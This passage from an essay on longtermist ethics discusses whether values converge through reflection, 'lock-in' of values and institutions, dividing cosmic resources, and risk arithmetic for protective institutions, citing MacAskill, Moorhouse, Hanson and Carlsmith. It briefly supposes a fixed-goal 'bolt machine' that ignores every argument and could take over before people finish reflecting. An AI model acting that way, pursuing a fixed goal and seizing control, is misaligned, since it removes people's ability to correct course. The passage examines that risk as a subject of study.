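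Moral views also seem to have improved over the last few centuries, but we judge the past by modern values, so any change towards those values would look like progress.

Greater wealth might make people more generous, since there is only so much they can spend on themselves. Billionaires today own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, that earns them $800 billion a year, of which they give away about $50 billion, or 6%.

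The essay's main argument against convergence applies whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people who learn them do not want to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up agreeing exactly. Even two people who want as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences count as the happiest. This is a good reason not to expect agreement on every detail. Rough agreement might be enough if many different futures are nearly as good as the best, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think few are. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be.

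Reflection would not change the bolt machine's goal, because the machine judges every argument by how many bolts accepting it would produce. Values can converge through reflection only if agents that care about getting their values right are in charge and no bolt machine takes over before they finish reflecting.

### Fixed goals that leave room for others

A fixed goal can leave most choices open. If an agent's goal is to make whatever the town council orders, for example, the council can still change what it orders. Forethought suggests that an institution could resist every source of change except a few it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Its founders might fix only the conditions for a good debate and leave the conclusions to later generations.

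Agents with different fixed goals can also divide resources between them. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine one group that wants a pleasant, familiar utopia and another that wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other galaxies within reach, both get nearly everything they want. The town could make a similar deal with the bolt machines, keeping its valley while they use the rest of the galaxy. A deal between bolt machines and nail machines would be harder, because both want as much steel as they can get.

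### Stability as protection

A society that locks nothing in may not keep its options open for long. Suppose a society with no safeguards has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of falling into a bad and permanent lock-in. Its chance of avoiding this for 100,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. If it instead sets up an institution that cuts the yearly risk to one in ten million, the chance rises to 99%.

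People may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which MacAskill calls the "lock-in paradox". Forethought also thinks some stability may be necessary to rule out bad values permanently. Space settlement may strengthen the case for this kind of lock-in. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk warned that an agent with very few resources might be able to destroy everything by triggering vacuum decay unless someone was guarding against it everywhere.

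But the protective institution's founders might use it to entrench their own values. If the chance of this is 5%, then for about the first 500 years the institution is more dangerous than having no safeguards, and after that it is safer. If the chance is 50%, the institution takes about 7,000 years to become the safer option. This calculation probably favours the institution too much, because it assumes that the society could not reduce its yearly risk in any other way.

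This danger underlies Hanson's warning about central powers. He thinks many people favour central control because they believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose a fair competition. He guesses that letting central bodies regulate competition would make values converge much faster than competition would. Carlsmith shares some of this worry. He compares suppressing future rivals to Cronus eating his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. But he concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least against locusts.

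A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* suggested a different aim for such institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching a great future to sailing to a small island. The reader replied that we will probably miss the island, so we should improve the ship, meaning that we should make society better at moving from worse conditions to better ones. An institution with this aim would protect people's ability to correct mistakes and forbid only the changes that would destroy that ability. It would still have to decide which changes those are, and it could make the same kinds of mistakes as the town's judges did when 10,000 copies of one woman asked for the vote.
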